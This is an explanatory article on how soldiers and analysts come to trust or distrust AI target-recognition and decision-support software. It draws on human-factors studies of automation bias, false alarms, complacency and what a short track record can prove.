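# How soldiers come to trust AI decision support, and when that trust fails

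## What does the system do, and what does trusting it mean?

An AI decision-support system is software that detects, classifies or ranks things, or recommends an action, and leaves the decision to a person. For example, a gunner in an armoured vehicle might be watching a camera feed of a tree line. Before she has noticed anyone, the software draws a box around a dark patch between two trunks, with the label "person" and the number 0.83 beside it. She has a few seconds to decide whether to turn the sight and look for herself, act as though the box is right, or dismiss it as a shadow. Researchers who study trust in these systems ask which she does, and whether that was sensible given how often the software is right.

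Manufacturers are already building such equipment. Breaking Defense describes a target-recognition model that the arms manufacturer BAE trains on simulated scenes and then loads onto the Bradley, an American infantry fighting vehicle, to help the soldiers inside detect threats on the ground. The US Army asked industry for software that would cut the time armoured crews take to detect, recognise and attack a target, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Army wants target recognition and detection algorithms with machine learning* (2023).

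Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) point out in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* that the word "support" is a little too positive. The software may help the operator, but it may also weaken the operator's part in the decision. The operator here is the soldier, analyst or officer who receives the software's output and acts on it or approves it.

### What the operator sees, and for how long

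Vision software runs on a weapon sight or a drone feed and puts boxes and labels over the scene, and the operator has seconds to act. Lafontaine (2025), in *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS*, an article from a US Army research centre, reports that soldiers watch the video from small drones themselves, for long stretches and over large areas of ground. The software would take over this task. In the Army's test version, the drone searches by itself and sends the targets it detects to a map on a soldier's handheld device. Brian Ward, a squad leader who gave feedback on the tests, called it "a game changer" and liked the idea of choosing which target to nominate for attack. The Army had not yet fielded the system in August 2025.

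A display can show more than a box around an object. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB's *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper from a German sensor manufacturer and a research institute, sketches a submarine periscope display with a warning that appears when the classifier has low confidence in an object's class and the operator's help is needed. In one example, a fishing boat's scores for "military" and "civilian" are too close for a clear decision, and a heatmap over the picture marks the harpoon as the part that pushed the score towards "military". For guarding a camp, the paper proposes a map with two security perimeters. Pop-up video shows anything moving inside the outer one, alongside a threat analysis and suggested countermeasures.

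In air-defence identification, the operator has seconds to minutes to decide, and often has no picture of the target. The operator sees a symbol moving across a radar display, and the software proposes an identity for it, such as friendly, hostile or unknown. The software can draw on the object's speed, height and course, and on identification friend or foe (IFF), radio equipment that queries an aircraft and uses its coded reply to help identify it. The American Patriot missile batteries and the Aegis system on warships do this work. Traditional decision aids use fixed rules rather than machine learning, as Nadibaidze and colleagues note, so the same input always gives the same output. That makes little difference to the operator, who cannot check the label by looking at the target.

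Targeting software, such as the American Maven Smart System and the Israeli Lavender, works on a scale of minutes to hours. It combines sources such as satellite images, communications and biometric data, and shows the operator a ranked list or a map of proposed targets. Nadibaidze and colleagues list its tasks as detecting, validating, nominating and prioritising targets. Some programs also estimate things that a camera can't show, such as whether a man has links with a terrorist organisation or how senior he is in it, from the pattern of his contacts. The analyst has more time than the gunner but also more to check, because the evidence behind one name on the list may be scattered across many records.

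### From sensor to alert

*Analyzing Errors in Controlled Turret System Given Target Location Input* (Karlson, Ban and colleagues, 2024) describes how target-recognition software that feeds a gun turret produces a box on the gunner's screen. A camera, an infrared sensor or a radar produces an image. A neural network searches the image for patterns typical of certain objects, which it learned from pictures in which people had marked and labelled those objects. For each object it finds, the network outputs the position of a box, a class label such as "tank" or "person", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. A higher score means that the network's output points more strongly to a relevant target inside the box. A score of 0.83 for "person" can be read as an 83% chance that the box holds a person only if somebody has checked that about 83 out of 100 such boxes do.

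The software then shows the box if the score is at or above a threshold, and shows nothing otherwise. An alert on a real threat is a hit, and an alert on something harmless is a false alarm. A real threat that produces no alert is a miss. No alert on something harmless is the desired result, but it goes unnoticed.

In tests, engineers compare the software's box with the correct one, divide the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover, and accept the detection only if the ratio is high enough. A box that hangs half off a real tank can therefore count as a false positive, though a gunner would probably find it useful. A box may also show a target's past position. Tweedell (2022), in *Human Agent Interaction for Intelligent Squad Weapon*, describes research in which the software combines its classifier with motion sensors and locks the box to the target's last known position. A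 soldier who mistakes that box for a new detection may aim at a place the target has left.

Somebody has to choose the threshold, and every choice costs something. Suppose that in an hour the camera passes over 100 people, 10 of them fighters and 90 of them farmers. The network tends to give fighters higher scores, but the two groups overlap. With invented numbers, the results at three settings might look like this:

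| Threshold | Fighters with a box (hits) | Fighters without a box (misses) | Farmers with a box (false alarms) | Farmers without a box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 88 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 1 | 15 | 75 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 0 | 40 | 50 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.3 catches the four fighters the system had missed, but it also puts boxes around 38 more farmers. The hit rate is the probability that a threat scores at or above the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the probability that a non-threat does. Lowering the threshold lets more scores through in both groups, so it cannot lower either rate, and raising the threshold cannot raise either rate. Engineers plot the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as a receiver operating characteristic curve, and changing the threshold moves the system to a different point on the same curve. Reducing both misses and false alarms takes a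 better classifier or a better sensor, so that the scores of fighters and farmers overlap less.

The setting also changes what a gunner can infer from a box or its absence. At 0.8, six of the eight people with boxes are fighters, but so are four of the 92 without. At 0.3, only ten of the 50 people with boxes are fighters, and everyone without a box is a farmer. Habits a gunner formed at one setting would be wrong at the other, even though the network is the same.

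### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an act

In *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review in *Human Factors*, Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behavior that can follow. In their account, beliefs about the machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the machine, and the person acts on that intention if circumstances allow. But circumstances often prevent this. Operators may trust an aid but have no time to switch it on, or find that using it takes more effort than it saves.

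People may also have to rely on a system they do not much trust, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) observe in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, their review of experiments on AI advice. A gunner in thick smoke is in that position if she has nothing to go on except the software's boxes over a thermal image. Her answers to a questionnaire about how much she trusts the software would be a poor guide to what she does with it.

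Reliance also takes two forms, and a person can show one without the other. The gunner follows an alert when she acts on a box that appears. She relies on silence when she sees no box, assumes the tree line is empty, and turns to the radio. Many human-factors researchers call following an alert "compliance" and keep the word "reliance" for trusting the silence. Here, "reliance" covers both.

Each form has its own characteristic error. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on automated decision aids, Skitka calls it a commission error when people follow an automated directive or warning without checking it against their other information, or even when that information contradicts it. An omission error happens when people miss a problem because the aid failed to detect it. Omission errors are probably harder to catch as they happen, because a commission error starts with something on the screen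 that a second crew member can question.

### The four outcomes of advice

The outcome of a piece of advice depends on whether it was right and whether the operator followed it. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports an experiment in which cadets at the US Military Academy and members of the public identified aircraft with the help of advice. The paper sorts the combinations of right or wrong advice, followed or not, as follows.

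| | The system is right | The system is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The operator follows it** | Correct use | Automation bias |
| **The operator rejects it** | Algorithm aversion | Correct rejection |

Suppose a gunner's screen labels a man "rifleman". If he has a rifle and she acts on the label, that is correct use. If he has a rifle but she dismisses the label, that is algorithm aversion. If he is carrying a rake, acting on the label is automation bias, and seeing the rake and holding fire is a correct rejection. The system can also fail to flag a threat. A crew that drives into an ambush because no box appeared has made an omission error, which is also automation bias if they gave the absence of a box more weight than it deserved.

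Real decisions are hard to sort into these cells. If the gunner had already spotted the man when the box appeared, nobody can tell whether she relied on the software or on her own eyes. Raees and Papangelis therefore add whether the person was right before the advice arrived, which makes eight cases. One of the three schemes they compare excludes cases where the person and the machine agreed from the start, because those cases give no information about reliance. Kahn and colleagues address the problem by asking participants for an answer before showing them the advice, and count them as following it only if they switch their answer to match.

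One wrong decision is also not enough to show "bias". If a soldier cannot check an aid that is right nine times in ten, and his own guess would be worse, he is right to follow the aid, and the one error in ten is bad luck. "Bias" is the right word when he could have known better, which is why Kahn and colleagues restrict this part of their analysis to the easier rounds, where participants could confirm the right answer by eye. Similarly, an operator who rejects a correct output because his own evidence pointed the other way has made a mistake, but he has not shown algorithm aversion.

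### Calibrated trust

Operators can't land in the two "correct" cells every time without already knowing the answer, but they can match their trust to the system's accuracy in the current conditions. Trust matched in this way is calibrated. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds what the system can do, and distrust when it falls short. Calibrated trust can be low, as when a soldier ignores a useless aid.

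A person's trust can be about right on average and still be wrong in situations that matter. Say the gunner's software finds 95 of 100 vehicles in open desert and 60 of 100 in a town at dusk (invented figures again). If her trust hardly changes between the two places, it has what Lee and See call poor resolution, meaning that a large change in the machine's capability produces only a small change in trust. They also ask how specific trust is, or whether a person trusts particular functions of the machine or the machine as a whole. The gunner might have good reason to trust the software to find people, but no good reason to trust it to tell a rifle from a rake.

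Operators who trust the software too much may fire on a farmer because it drew a box around him, or walk into an ambush because it didn't mark the attackers. Those who trust it too little may dismiss a correct warning of an incoming missile, or shoot down an airliner that the software correctly identified as civilian.

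## What makes a soldier trust a system before using it?

Suppose the gunner's unit receives its detection software on a Monday. A contractor gives a one-hour briefing, the sergeant mentions that another battalion likes it, and the first exercise is on Thursday. By Monday evening she already trusts the software to some degree, although she has not yet seen it draw a box. This initial trust will affect how much attention she pays to the boxes on Thursday and how she interprets the first bad one.

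### What it does, how it works and what it is for

Lee and See group the information people base trust on into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does, including how reliable and predictable it is. Process is how it operates and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is what the designers built it for and whether the operator is using it that way.

On Monday the gunner knows about the software's performance only at second hand. The contractor says it finds nine vehicles in ten, but she doesn't know where anyone tested it. She knows a little about its process, namely that the network learned from labelled pictures. If she also hears that most of the pictures showed desert, she can work out that the figure may not hold in a wet forest. She learned the software's purpose, finding vehicles, from the briefing. She was hoping to find men with rifles,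 so a good record with vehicles should reassure her less.

In an experiment that Lee and See discuss, Muir and Moray gave operators a written description of what an automated system was for. The operators started with faith in the system's purpose, and a sense of how predictable it was came last. A newly equipped soldier is in much the same position, since a description of the purpose is most of what she has. In 1987 Muir had proposed roughly the reverse order, in which trust starts with performance and only later deepens into something like faith. Lee and See add that trust can be fragile when it rests on only one of these bases and tends to be stable when it rests on several.

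### The person, the circumstances and the history

*Trust in automation: integrating empirical evidence on factors that influence trust* (Hoff and Bashir, 2015) reviewed 127 experiments from 2002 to 2013 and divided the variation in trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation. Situational trust depends on the circumstances, and learned trust depends on what the person knows about the system from experience.

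A soldier's general disposition to trust probably matters most before she has used a system, because Lee and See report that general expectations dominate while a situation is ambiguous and matter less as a relationship develops. A trusting soldier is not necessarily careless. Lee and See describe a 1993 study by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability was constant, compared with 18.7% for low scorers. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the machine can do, though they say the idea needs more research. An army that picked sceptics to monitor its detection software might not get closer checking.

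Pearson (2016) treats workload and perceived risk as situational influences on trust. The gunner has little of either during a briefing, but in Thursday's exercise she may have to listen to a radio while a driver asks her where to go.

Even learned trust begins to form before a soldier uses the system. Lee and See say that initial trust draws on past experience of similar situations, some of which can be indirect. If the gunner's last thermal sight kept raising alarms over cattle, she will probably carry some of that annoyance over to the new software, fairly or not. She can learn from the new software's own hits and errors only once she uses it.

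### Trust against self-confidence

A gunner who trusts the software may still ignore it if she trusts her own eyes more. *Does the domain of technology impact user trust* (Pak, 2016) cites Lee and Moray (1994) for the finding that people often don't use automation when their confidence in doing a task themselves exceeds their trust in the automation. Lee and Moray studied operators of a simulated process plant who could control parts of it by hand or automatically.

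In an invented example, four soldiers all know that a detection aid finds eight of every ten hidden people. Each soldier uses the aid if it seems better than searching alone.

| Soldier | Thinks they find alone | Really find alone | Choice | Result of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest novice | 5 | 5 | Uses the aid | 3 more found |
| Overconfident novice | 9 | 5 | Searches alone | 3 fewer found |
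| Confident expert | 9 | 9 | Searches alone | 1 more found |
| Self-doubting expert | 6 | 9 | Uses the aid | 1 fewer found |

All four trust the aid exactly as much as its accuracy warrants, but two of them still choose badly because they misjudge their own accuracy. Soldiers whose army teaches them only how accurate the aid is can still choose badly, because deciding whether to rely on it means comparing its accuracy with their own.

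A novice who knows his limits tends to rely on the aid, which is sensible as long as it works, but he is also the person least able to notice when it doesn't. An expert is better able to catch its errors but more likely to dismiss it, even in conditions where it would outperform her. A soldier who trusts neither the aid nor himself has no good option. Lee and See describe drivers who had little trust in either automated hazard signs or their own judgment, a combination that increased their workload.

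Riley found in 1996 that pilots, who were used to automation, trusted and relied on it more than students did, so expertise doesn't always lead to distrust of machines. A veteran gunner, however, may be highly skilled at her task and have no experience with automation. She also rarely has to choose between relying entirely on the system and ignoring it, since she can leave the boxes on and search for herself as well.

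### Ground controllers and drones

The best-known survey of American troops on this subject concerned armed drones. Between 2014 and early 2015, Macdonald and Schneider asked about 450 joint terminal attack controllers and joint fires observers whether they would prefer a crewed or an uncrewed aircraft in various scenarios (*Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare*, 2018). The controllers direct air strikes from the ground, and the observers supply them with targeting information.

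Respondents in Macdonald and Schneider's study mostly wanted crewed aircraft when troops were in danger. Almost 90% preferred them when the enemy was close and the risk of friendly fire was high, and 63% did when both the aircrew and the ground troops faced high risk. In interviews, controllers said they would rather have one crewed A-10 attack aircraft than ten remotely piloted aircraft. Macdonald and Schneider separate confidence, the belief that a drone can do the mission, from trust, the willingness to use it for the mission. They could not find how much confidence is needed to produce trust.

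Controllers who had directed armed drones in combat did not differ significantly in their preferences from those who had not. Respondents with an above-average share of drone missions leaned slightly more towards drones, but a gap at least that large would appear by chance about three times in ten if experience had no effect (p = 0.308). Preference for drones was twice as high among those who had more contact than average with drone crews, but this difference was not significant either (p = 0.1146).

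Drone operators and a former controller objected strongly to the survey. In *Fuzzy Thinking about Drones*, Askonas and Howard (2018) argue that it measured unfamiliarity, because most respondents had probably never worked much with armed drones, which were scarce outside special operations units before about 2010. They also point out that in Iraq and Afghanistan, drones hit US troops in one documented case and crewed aircraft did so in dozens, though they concede that crewed aircraft were more numerous.

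*Trust, Troops, and Reapers* (Anderson, Blair and colleagues, 2018) compares the stated preferences with what controllers did. During the fighting in Sirte, Libya, over 70% of strikes by Reaper drones were "danger close", near enough to put friendly troops at significant risk, and some landed within 25 metres of them. In Manbij, Syria, Predator and Reaper drones carried out about 40% of the coalition's strikes. The paper also criticises the survey's sample because it included observers, who are not certified to direct air strikes, and because respondents recruited one another in a "snowball" that may have gathered groups of like-minded friends. The survey did not record who belonged to special operations units, where experience with drones was concentrated.

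The sampling criticisms are fair, although the critics were writing before the full study appeared as *Battlefield Responses to New Technologies*. The strike figures are weaker evidence of controllers' preferences than they seem, because a controller can prefer a crewed aircraft and still call a Reaper because it is overhead and carries a smaller warhead. Anderson and colleagues' own numbers can be read either way, since drones flew a third of the US Air Force's sorties in the region in 2015 but made only about 7% of the strikes. They attribute the gap to the aircraft's different roles, and note that drones often found the targets that other aircraft hit.

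The study is an indirect guide to trust in detection software. A Reaper has a human pilot, and the controller talks to that pilot by radio. The respondents disliked that the pilot was far away and ran no risk, which is a different complaint from distrusting an algorithm.

### Officers and cadets on AI

In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) asked officers directly about trust in AI. He surveyed them in October 2023 at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which train people for the most senior posts. In his article for the Modern War Institute, he reports nearly 100 usable responses and says the sample does not represent the US military as a whole.

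Lushenko used a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies all the features in a description of a product or policy. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI-enabled technology that the Army uses in a large war against a peer adversary. The descriptions varied nine features, such as the technology's precision, how much control humans keep, and how many civilians die. After each description, the officer rated their trust from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust), and Lushenko rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. Because the features varied independently, he could measure how much each one mattered by averaging the ratings of every description that contained it.

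| Feature of the technology | Mean trust (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Maximum precision | 0.70 |
| Substantial precision | 0.62 |
| Moderate precision | 0.59 |
| Control shared between human and machine | 0.68 |
| Fully autonomous | 0.59 |
| Used for intelligence collection | 0.68 |
| High contribution to the mission | 0.67 |
| International regulation | 0.67 |
| US regulation | 0.66 |
| Fewest soldiers saved | 0.58 |
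| Most civilian deaths | 0.47 |

Average trust differed by less than half a point on the original five-point scale between moderate and maximum precision. Civilian deaths had a much larger effect, and at the highest level they pulled the average just below the midpoint. Full autonomy reduced trust further when the technology carried out strikes. The officers did not seem to care whether the technology worked on the ground, in the air or in space, or whether China and Russia had it too.

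Precision and contribution to the mission are part of what Lee and See call performance. None of the nine features told the officers how the software reached its answers, so the experiment can't show how much understanding the process would have added to their trust. Some of the ratings may also measure approval more than trust. An officer who gives a technology a low rating because it kills many civilians may be quite sure that it will work exactly as described.

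Researchers often assume that younger personnel will trust AI, as Lushenko and Sparrow (2024) note in *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets’ Attitudes About Future War*. In November 2023, Lushenko extended his survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains students at American universities to become officers. The cadets trusted the technology more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to accept a less accurate system with more false alarms, particularly if it contributed a lot to the mission. Lushenko does not attribute this to misplaced optimism, and the cadets may have weighed errors against success differently from the senior officers. If so, telling the cadets the error rate would not make the two groups agree.

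### Stated trust and actual behaviour

Lushenko's survey can't really test whether service members defer uncritically to machines, though he takes its results to contradict scholars who claim they do. Uncritical deference means following a wrong output, and the officers never saw an output. They rated descriptions and, as Lushenko acknowledges, did so without the lack of sleep and the anxiety of a real crisis. To measure reliance, researchers have to give people advice and record whether they take it, as Kahn and colleagues did with the West Point cadets.

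What people say about a system can contradict how they use it. Lee and See cite work by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people said they preferred automated aids to human ones, but disregarded the automated aids more often. An army that had only the questionnaire answers would have prepared for overreliance and missed that people were relying on the aids too little.

### Reliance without trust

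Surveys also tend to treat soldiers as customers deciding whether to adopt a product, but the gunner didn't choose her software. Lushenko observes that even senior officers may have to adopt AI if political and military leaders direct it, and a gunner has far less say.

Much of the pressure is informal. Leaders set norms about what good soldiers do, and Lushenko suggests that soldiers may use AI to impress those leaders. He also describes "trust by proxy", in which people decide how far to trust a machine by watching others use it. Talk can have a similar effect. Bliss, Dunn and Fuller found in 1995 that people responded more slowly to warnings after false alarms, but that gossip understating the false-alarm rate counteracted the slowdown. The sergeant's remark on Monday could likewise make the gunner more willing to trust the software, even if the other battalion had no good reason to like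 it.

Rank makes disagreement harder. If the platoon leader has praised the software in front of everyone, a private who thinks it has mistaken a man with a rake for a rifleman has to contradict the platoon leader as well as the software's label. Written doctrine can have a subtler effect, since Lee and See report that rules raise people's expectations of good performance in normal operation but can do harm when conditions depart from normal. A crew drilled to treat every box the software draws as a threat may keep doing so in a village where half the boxes are around farmers.

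Fear of blame could make soldiers either more or less willing to follow an AI system's alerts. If a gunner ignores a correct alert, there is a record that she was warned, so she has a reason to follow alerts she doubts. Lushenko found that officers who endorsed congressional approval for military AI trusted it more, though the statistical support was weak (p < 0.10). His interpretation is that such approval may shield commanders when something goes wrong. But Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcome is the same. A gunner who expects to be judged this way has a reason to hold fire whatever the screen shows.

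Some soldiers rely on a system because a procedure tells them to. Kahn and colleagues, drawing on Dorsey and Bo, argue that people often blame software for human error. Their argument makes an exception for cases where standard operating procedures tell operators to carry out the software's recommendations without critical thinking. A gunner ordered to engage every box the software draws may do so even if she thinks the software is rubbish, so her compliance should not be called automation bias. Training her to be more sceptical would not change what she does. Responsibility lies with the people who wrote the procedure and those who approved it without finding out how often the boxes are wrong.

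Such procedures can be reasonable in some settings. If a missile will arrive in seconds and the software identifies missiles better than any crew can, ordering crews to follow it may save more lives than letting each operator decide. But justifying that order requires tests in the conditions where the crew will fight, which the institution can run and the gunner can't. Many procedures probably let operators override the system's output formally, while commanders question everyone who does. So if a crew followed a wrong label, an investigator would need to find out what happened to the last crew that rejected a label.

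## What does a track record teach an operator?

By Thursday evening the gunner has checked thirty of the software's boxes through her sight. Twenty-nine were labeled correctly, and the other was a cow labeled as a person. The crew of the next vehicle also checked thirty boxes and found no errors. Both crews can now judge the software by its track record instead of a briefing, but they probably disagree about it more than their evidence justifies.

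### Why a failure outweighs a success

A simple model of learning, which psychologists call the delta rule, treats the gunner's opinion as a running estimate of how often the software is right. After each box she moves the estimate part of the way towards what just happened:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the box was right and 0 if it was wrong. Suppose her estimate is 0.9 and her learning rate is 0.1. A right answer raises the estimate to 0.91, while a wrong one lowers it to 0.81, and it then takes about six right answers in a row to bring it back to 0.9. The failure moves her estimate nine times as far as the success because she expected success. At an estimate of 0.5, either outcome would have moved it by 0.05. So people can react more strongly to failures than to successes without being biased against the machine.

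Measured trust shows a similar pattern. *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians’ Trust* reports participants' trust in the signals that automated cars display to pedestrians. Average trust was 4.75 at the start, rose to 5.32 after the signals had worked reliably, and fell to 4.04 after some had malfunctioned. The fall was more than twice the rise. Participants gave these ratings after whole phases of the experiment, so the ratings don't show how much a single failure lowers trust.

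In experiments at the University of Western Australia, undergraduates classified ships with an automated adviser and estimated its reliability after every ship. The adviser's accuracy changed without warning, and the students' estimates followed slowly and never quite caught up. The estimates also swung with the adviser's latest result. The best-fitting model overall runs two delta rules at once, a slow one for normal use and a fast one that takes over when recent results are surprising. But the students varied a lot, and a model with no learning fitted some best.

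A fast learning rate is useful if the software may have changed overnight, but it discards useful evidence if the software is the same. At a rate of 0.1, the gunner gives most of the weight to her last ten or so boxes, so a long record counts for little more than a short one. After a failure, people may also go back to relying on the software more slowly than the arithmetic implies. *How Can I Trust You?*, a 2025 driving study, hypothesised that drivers would check the automation more as soon as it failed and relax only gradually once it worked again, because they would first have to revise their idea of how it behaves.

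### Early errors and easy errors

Experiments have given conflicting results on whether early or late errors damage trust more. An early error ought to do more damage, because a system that first fails on its third use has been right only two times in three, while one that first fails on its 300th has been right 299 times in 300. *How Can I Trust You?* describes one study in which late failures did more damage and another in which early failures did, and gives the studies' different methods as a likely reason. The first study used a questionnaire after the session, when a late failure would still have been fresh in people's minds.

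Early failures could also do more lasting harm than later ones, even if the immediate drop in trust is no larger. If the gunner switches the boxes off after a bad first morning, she won't see the correct ones that afternoon, so her opinion can't recover. A soldier who sees the same failure after a month of use will probably keep the software on and see how it performs next.

Mislabeling the cow may lower the gunner's trust in the software more than one error should, because she could see at a glance that it was a cow. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson reported in 2006 that people whose aid made mistakes on easy targets later disagreed with it more on difficult ones, where they needed its help most. It is usually sound to infer that a person who fails at easy tasks will fail at hard ones, since a recruit who can't spot a tank in an open field won't find one under a net. The inference is much less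 safe with a neural network, which may detect a hidden man from a faint patch of heat and still mislabel livestock. The gunner also sees a skewed sample of the software's errors, because she notices the ones that are easy for a human to spot but can miss the difficult ones.

### The camouflaged soldier

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) tested how people react to such errors on a task similar to the gunner's. In three studies, students at Cameron University in Oklahoma looked at slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a nearby Army post, and judged whether each showed a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid also gave its own answer.

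The students at first considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted it even when it was reliable. Their high expectations probably increased their distrust, because people adjust their trust more when results fall further short of what they expected.

Explaining why the aid might err prevented the loss of trust and led students to rely on the aid more. But Dzindolet and colleagues found that the explanation raised trust even when the aid had not earned it. The students apparently used the explanation to excuse errors rather than to predict future ones.

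An army could easily repeat this mistake. Suppose a contractor tells the gunner that the software confuses cows with people because both are warm and roughly the same size at long range. The explanation has improved her judgment if she then double-checks every distant "person" in cattle country and relaxes elsewhere. If it only reassures her about the error, she is more likely to accept the software's next mistake. A trust questionnaire would show a higher score in both cases, so a trainer has to watch what she does near the next herd to tell which has happened.

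### False alarms, misses and the habits they leave

A false alarm and a miss each count as one error in a record, but they give an operator reason to change different habits. After many false alarms, the gunner has reason to ignore boxes or respond to them late, while after several misses she has reason to stop trusting an empty screen and watch the raw camera feed herself.

Dixon and Wickens built this distinction into a model in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control* (2006). Their participants flew a simulated drone while searching for targets and watching the aircraft's instruments. False alarms mainly affected whether people followed alerts, and misses mainly affected whether they relied on silence as a sign that nothing was wrong. The division was less clear in later experiments, where false alarms also made people less willing to rely on silence.

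False alarms might have this wider effect because they are harder to ignore than misses, which make no noise. In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) made the two kinds of error equally noticeable. They had 68 people monitor simulated drones with a collision-avoidance aid that was prone either to misses or to false alarms. Trust fell by similar amounts with both aids.

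People still behaved differently depending on the aid's errors, following its alerts more often when it was prone to misses and relying on the absence of alerts more often when it was prone to false alarms. This is sensible, because an aid that rarely raises a false alarm is usually right when it alerts, and one that alerts at almost everything is usually right when it doesn't. Two crews can therefore give the same trust score and behave in opposite ways. An officer who asks only "how much do you trust it?" won't learn whether his gunners are ignoring the aid's alerts or failing to search where it hasn't alerted.

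In the field, false alarms are usually easier to notice than misses. A gunner who turns her sight onto a box drawn by the software finds out at once if it is a false alarm. She finds out about a miss only if she spots the man herself or he shoots. Her first complaint to the contractor will therefore probably be that the software draws too many boxes. If the contractor responds by raising the detection threshold, she will see fewer false alarms, but the software will miss more people and she won't notice most of those misses.

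People may also learn from the number of alerts alone. Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton, in work involving the US Naval Research Laboratory, found that participants seemed indifferent to how the automation behaved and paid attention only to how often it raised an alarm. They attributed this to the task's simple rewards and the lack of any explicit penalty for trusting the automation. Soldiers face such consequences in combat, but an exercise with no penalty for a wrong box might produce the same indifference.

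### How a steady record breeds inattention

In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) gave 24 adults a flight simulation with three tasks. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while software monitored four gauges and corrected faults. Sixteen faults occurred in every ten-minute block. The researchers told participants that the software was not completely reliable and that they had to catch any faults it missed.

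For half the participants, the software caught the same number of the 16 faults in every block, 14 for some and 9 for the rest. For the other half, it alternated between 14 and 9 every ten minutes.

People with the alternating software soon caught more than 80% of the faults it missed, while people with the steady software caught far fewer from the second ten-minute block onwards. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the steady-software group improved but never caught up with the other group.

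People became about as inattentive with software that steadily caught 9 faults in 16 as with software that steadily caught 14. Within that range, their inattention depended on how steady the software was rather than how accurate. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that people form a view of a machine early and stop revising it if nothing prompts them to. They suspected that software with 99% reliability could cause the same problem, but they didn't test it.

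The setup also made the inattention hard to correct. A fault that neither the software nor the participant caught fixed itself after ten seconds, so a participant who wasn't looking at the gauges saw no sign of the miss, and the software's record still looked clean to him. The gunner is in the same position when her screen is empty. If she watches the tree line less, she sees fewer of the software's misses and it seems more reliable to her.

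Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported the fuller study, with 40 participants. The gap between steady and varying software opened after about 20 minutes. When watching the gauges was the only task, the gap disappeared and people caught the failures very efficiently. In the 1992 report, participants who watched the gauges closely steered and managed fuel about as well as those who didn't, so leaving the gauges to the software brought no measurable gain on the other tasks.

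In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, a review of research on health care and human factors, Lyell and Coiera (2017) found that automation bias also appeared when people had only one task, typically when they were making a diagnosis and the machine's answer was difficult to verify. An army therefore could not solve the problem just by giving somebody nothing to do except check the software. Lyell and Coiera link the bias to mental load, which a hard problem can create without a second task. They also warn that few of the studies tested statistically whether people with the aid did worse than a control group, so it is less certain how large the problem is than that it exists.

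An experiment with radiologists shows that a short track record can be enough to earn trust. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

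| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the experts still lost nearly half their accuracy. The experiment had no group that saw errors from the start, so it can't separate the effect of the ten good suggestions from the effect of receiving suggestions at all. Still, the readers kept following advice through a series in which nearly a third of it was wrong. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that complacency affects novices and experts alike and that simple practice does not overcome it, so a unit can't count on time with the equipment to correct the problem in soldiers.

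### How much thirty clean uses prove

The crew in the next vehicle saw thirty boxes and no errors, and may feel that the software hardly ever fails. Statistics supports a much weaker claim. If the software is wrong with probability p on each use, and the uses are independent, the chance of n uses without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance has dropped to 5%:

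(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Uses without an error | Upper bound by the rule (3/n) | Exact upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 26% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Thirty clean uses are therefore compatible with an error rate of nearly 10%. Software with a 5% error rate would get through thirty uses without an error about 21% of the time. To bring the upper bound on the error rate down to 1%, the crew would need 300 clean uses, and few crews will check that many results in an exercise.

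The error with the cow makes less difference than the gunner thinks. The upper bound on the error rate is about 15% with one error in thirty uses, compared with 10% with none. The two crews have nearly the same evidence, and if they pooled it, they would have one error in sixty uses and a better estimate than either has alone.

What a track record shows also depends on which uses the crew counts. Thirty correct boxes are evidence about false alarms but not about misses, because the software draws no box around a person it misses. To estimate the miss rate, the crew has to count real threats. If the camera swept the trees 300 times and the software found all ten of the soldiers hiding there, the sample size is ten, and the software may still miss about a quarter of the people it looks for. An alert is also less likely to be real when threats are rarer, even if both error rates stay the same.

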